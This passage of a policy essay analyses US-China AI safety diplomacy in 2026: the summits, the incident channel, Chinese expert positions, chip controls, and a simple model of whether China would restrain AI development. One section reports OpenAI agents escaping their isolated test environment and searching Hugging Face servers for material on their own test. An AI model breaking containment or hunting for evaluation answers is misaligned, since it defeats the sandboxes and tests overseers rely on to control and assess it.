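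Formal talks then stopped for two years. The incoming Trump administration dismissed AI safety, and Gewirtz recalls Vice President JD Vance mocking it. But in late 2025 Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The American position changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. By mid-September they had not begun, and The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reported that they might take place that month.

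The US and Chinese governments each gave their own account of the three summits of 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives the Chinese account of the May summit. For September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* give the White House version, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives Beijing's. For November, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* give the American account, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

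| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, with no stated scope; both countries should promote AI's development and governance |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, and an AI safety channel | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
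| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in major military operations | More communication and coordination against AI safety risks, so that AI stays under human control |

American accounts of what was agreed in Shenzhen go further than Chinese ones. Trump spoke afterwards of guardrails without saying what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua mentions neither. If Bessent is right, the agreement extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. It would limit how armies use AI but not how companies develop it, so it would fall outside the four levels of restraint.

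The incident channel, which is restraint at the first level, is the most concrete result so far. It began as an American proposal, according to The Indian Express, and China accepted it in September. Neither side's account of the Shenzhen meeting reports a result from the round of talks due in November. Trump and Xi were to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

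#### The conditions in Chinese commentary

Chinese experts published their own terms around the May summit, and Concordia AI summarised them:

- **Xiao Qian** of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She wanted exchanges on testing, parallel exercises for AI emergencies and a channel for reporting incidents. She also feared that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.
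- **Sun Chenghao**, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and work out its practical details. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on red lines.
- **Cai Cuihong** of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity. China would exchange incident reports and testing methods, but would not submit to assessments defined by the United States alone. She also said that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

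None of the three asked the United States to lift its chip controls before talks could start, which is a change from Geneva. They also did not propose that either country train fewer or smaller models. The technical exchanges that Xiao and Cai wanted are close to what Matt Sheehan of Carnegie considers achievable. He told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain and would put the effort into working-level talks on how each country tests its models.

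The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. People's Daily published a more welcoming commentary on 1 June, though Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) describes its welcome as conditional.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. This is close to what Cai had warned against. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. Beijing is therefore willing to keep talking under tighter controls,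 though talking commits it to very little.

### Whether American pressure weakens cautious voices

A Chinese scientist who calls for slower development while the United States restricts China's access to chips can easily seem to be serving American interests. This is the main way American pressure could weaken the experts. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes the same problem between governments in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He writes that past talks turned into airings of grievances, and that Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

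The argument that US actions weaken Chinese safety experts is plausible, but the evidence concerns diplomats and editorial writers more than scientists. There is no known public case of a Chinese expert losing an argument over AI safety because of US chip controls. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a call to ban superintelligence in October 2025, three years after the United States began restricting advanced AI chips. Gao Wen opposed a slowdown because he objected to stopping progress over a single worry, and he could have made that objection without the controls.

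Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues the opposite in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before one of the Trump-Xi summits. He predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and he thinks only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. The 1996 nuclear test ban gives him some support, since foreign pressure helped bring China to sign. But the other declared nuclear powers had already stopped testing by then, so they had more standing to demand that China stop than the US has while it is still racing on AI.

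The Trump administration eased pressure on China by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the company's best. Chinese AI companies wanted it, but Beijing held up the purchases. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials were debating whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders".

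Beijing kept its own companies short of computing power to avoid relying on a supply that Washington could cut off. This caution was reasonable, since Trump said on 20 November that he would be willing to see no chips go to China at all. A partial easing of chip restrictions does little to reassure China if a president can reverse it, so a short American slowdown might not reassure it much either.

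The closest the US has come to restraint so far is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Chinese scientists were rejecting a general slowdown within days of the essays Anthropic and OpenAI published in December. This is a poor test of the conditional view, because the rest of the American industry kept racing and all the restrictions on China remained.

### Whether American warnings and accidents strengthen them

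American accidents have given Chinese writers a way to discuss loss of control without criticising China. On 24 July 2026, four days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published a commentary on the break-in by Zhong Yan (2026), titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?").

Zhong began by saying that something people had long feared had happened. OpenAI had loosened the agents' safety limits to find out how well they could hack, but kept them off the internet. The agents broke out and searched Hugging Face's servers for material on their own test. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and goes through the teacher's drawers for the answers.

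The commentary then explained why an AI system without malice could still be dangerous, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because it has no other goal. Zhong concluded that it is not enough for every sentence an AI produces to be safe, because hundreds of small actions can add up to a result no designer imagined. This matters in China because binding AI rules there have dealt mostly with the content AI systems produce.

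Zhong also reported that experts disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, put the probability of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real. The commentary called on leading companies to develop AI prudently, and called for clear limits on what agents may decide and records that let people trace what the agents did.

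However, the commentary rejected any refusal to develop AI. Zhong blamed the accident on the American habit of letting the market lead and said that strict European regulation harmed innovation. A Chinese expert could cite the commentary to support tighter rules for agents, but not to support a cap on training. It also carries less weight than the article on an intelligence explosion that the journal itself published in November, because it appeared on the website under an individual byline.

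On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for vigilance against frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety limits and attack outside production systems. OpenAI's agents had done all three in July. Her description is better evidence of American influence than a general warning about loss of control would be, because it matches a particular event. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to CNA. If China adopts it, the standard will bind developers, who now have mostly guidelines. But the CAC had already listed loss of control among the risks of agents in May, before the July break-in.

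#### The mixed effect of Mythos

The release of Mythos had a less clear effect. Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected that it was American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Sheehan heard in May from some contacts who thought officials saw Mythos as another cyber problem they could handle, and from others who found officials shaken.

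Fear of Mythos can support both a rule against dangerous agents and an effort to build a Chinese equivalent. Beijing pushed domestic companies to match Mythos. Lee expects a similarly mixed response to AI agents in general, because officials see them as both a danger and a chance to leap ahead.

Chinese experts who urge caution can point to an accident that starts in an American laboratory as a sign that developers, including Chinese ones, can lose control of AI. An American advance is more useful to those who want China to speed up, because it suggests that the United States might use AI against China.

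#### Chinese readers of Western warnings

American and other Western warnings also reach China without official help. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how Chinese media covered four Western essays and published his findings in AI Frontiers. He estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, each reached more than a million readers, while *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which focus more on American strategy, each reached hundreds of thousands.

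About 85 percent of his 61 main sources took no position of their own. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car was already over a cliff. Zhihu threads about *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views.

Chinese editors removed much of the politics from the four essays. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, which is central to all four. One translation changed "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) to "large state entities", and a financial news site cut the paragraph in which Amodei calls the Party a threat. Duff thinks individual editors made most of these choices, partly to protect themselves. The cuts probably help the warnings circulate. Chinese coverage mainly presents Amodei as worried about AI and seldom as wanting to hold China back.

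Page views and neutral summaries don't show that anyone agreed with the essays. Few of Duff's sources were state-affiliated outlets, though two of the essays appeared in The Paper, a state media outlet, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Duff suggests that commentators pass such ideas on to policymakers. Sheehan's research on how China makes AI rules supports this route in general, but neither has traced a rule back to one of these essays.

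Duff's findings help explain why Chinese concern grew during the two years without official talks. The second AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, had a much stronger passage on loss of control. According to Concordia AI figures cited by The Korea Times, monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese experts therefore made progress at home when Washington was not urging Beijing to be cautious, though some of the growth in papers may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole.

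This is the best available evidence on what happens without persuasion by American officials, which is one of the two meanings of "absent US pressure". It does not show what would happen without competition, because the race continued throughout. The progress was also limited. People involved in the 2025 framework told Sheehan that AI safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

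### What would still drive China without an American race

China would have strong reasons to develop AI quickly even if the United States stopped. Three are easy to identify:

- **Growth.** The AI Plus plan sets targets for spreading AI agents through the economy by 2027 and 2030, and officials would still have to meet them.
- **Rivalry at home.** Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete for the same customers, so any of them that slowed down alone could lose business to the others.
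- **Prestige.** After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a new confidence among China's leaders. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure.

The prestige of leading might even grow if the Americans paused, because overtaking them would become easier. But Beijing could solve the problem of domestic rivalry without Washington, by binding all Chinese companies to the same limit.

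Domestic regulation could also push China towards restraint. Sheehan describes a Chinese pattern he calls "control, harness, govern", in which the state first controls a technology's political effects, then spreads the technology through the economy, and finally deals with the social damage. With the internet, the last stage included data protection laws and a crackdown on the largest companies. He thinks AI is now at the start of that stage. Gewirtz also thinks a broader crackdown on AI companies is inevitable.

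If they are right, Chinese regulation of AI will tighten for domestic reasons whatever the United States does. But the internet crackdown dealt with financial, social and political risks, and it came after the companies had grown very large. A similar delay in regulating AI that could escape control would be dangerous.

### Applying the example of G, T and D

In the earlier invented example comparing the three views, China's leaders weigh the gain from racing (G, set at 3), the extra loss from holding back while the United States races (T, set at 4) and the damage they expect from their own racing (D). They hold back if D is above 3 when the United States also holds back, or above 7 when it races.

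The best-supported conclusion is that T is well above zero. Complaints about containment are weak evidence for this, because Chinese officials benefit from blaming Washington. The H200 case is better evidence, because Beijing accepted a real shortage of computing power to avoid depending on the United States.

D has probably risen since 2024. The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Wang's warning and the planned standard for agents all suggest this, though none of them has required China to give up much. In the example, D might have risen from 2 to 4. At 4, China would hold back if the United States did, as the conditional view predicts. But both values are below 7, so China would race today in either case, and its present conduct cannot show which value is closer to the truth.

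G is the hardest to estimate. If growth and prestige put it at 5, a D of 4 would be too low to keep China from racing, even if America had stopped. The evidence slightly favours the conditional view, because Chinese objections have concentrated on who designs the limits and who benefits from them. A single clear statement from Beijing that it would refuse equal limits would reverse that judgement.

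The self-restraint view has less support. In the example, China would stop while the United States raced only if D exceeded 7. Chinese leaders have not yet made a large economic or military sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk.

The values also depend on the kind of restraint. China gives up almost nothing by joining an incident channel, so G and T might each be 0.5. If the channel prevented damage worth 2, China would accept it even while the United States raced, as it did in September. With a cap on training, China would give up far more and could fall permanently behind, so American conduct matters most for a cap. It matters much less for testing, incident reports and rules for agents, which Chinese experts can pursue now.
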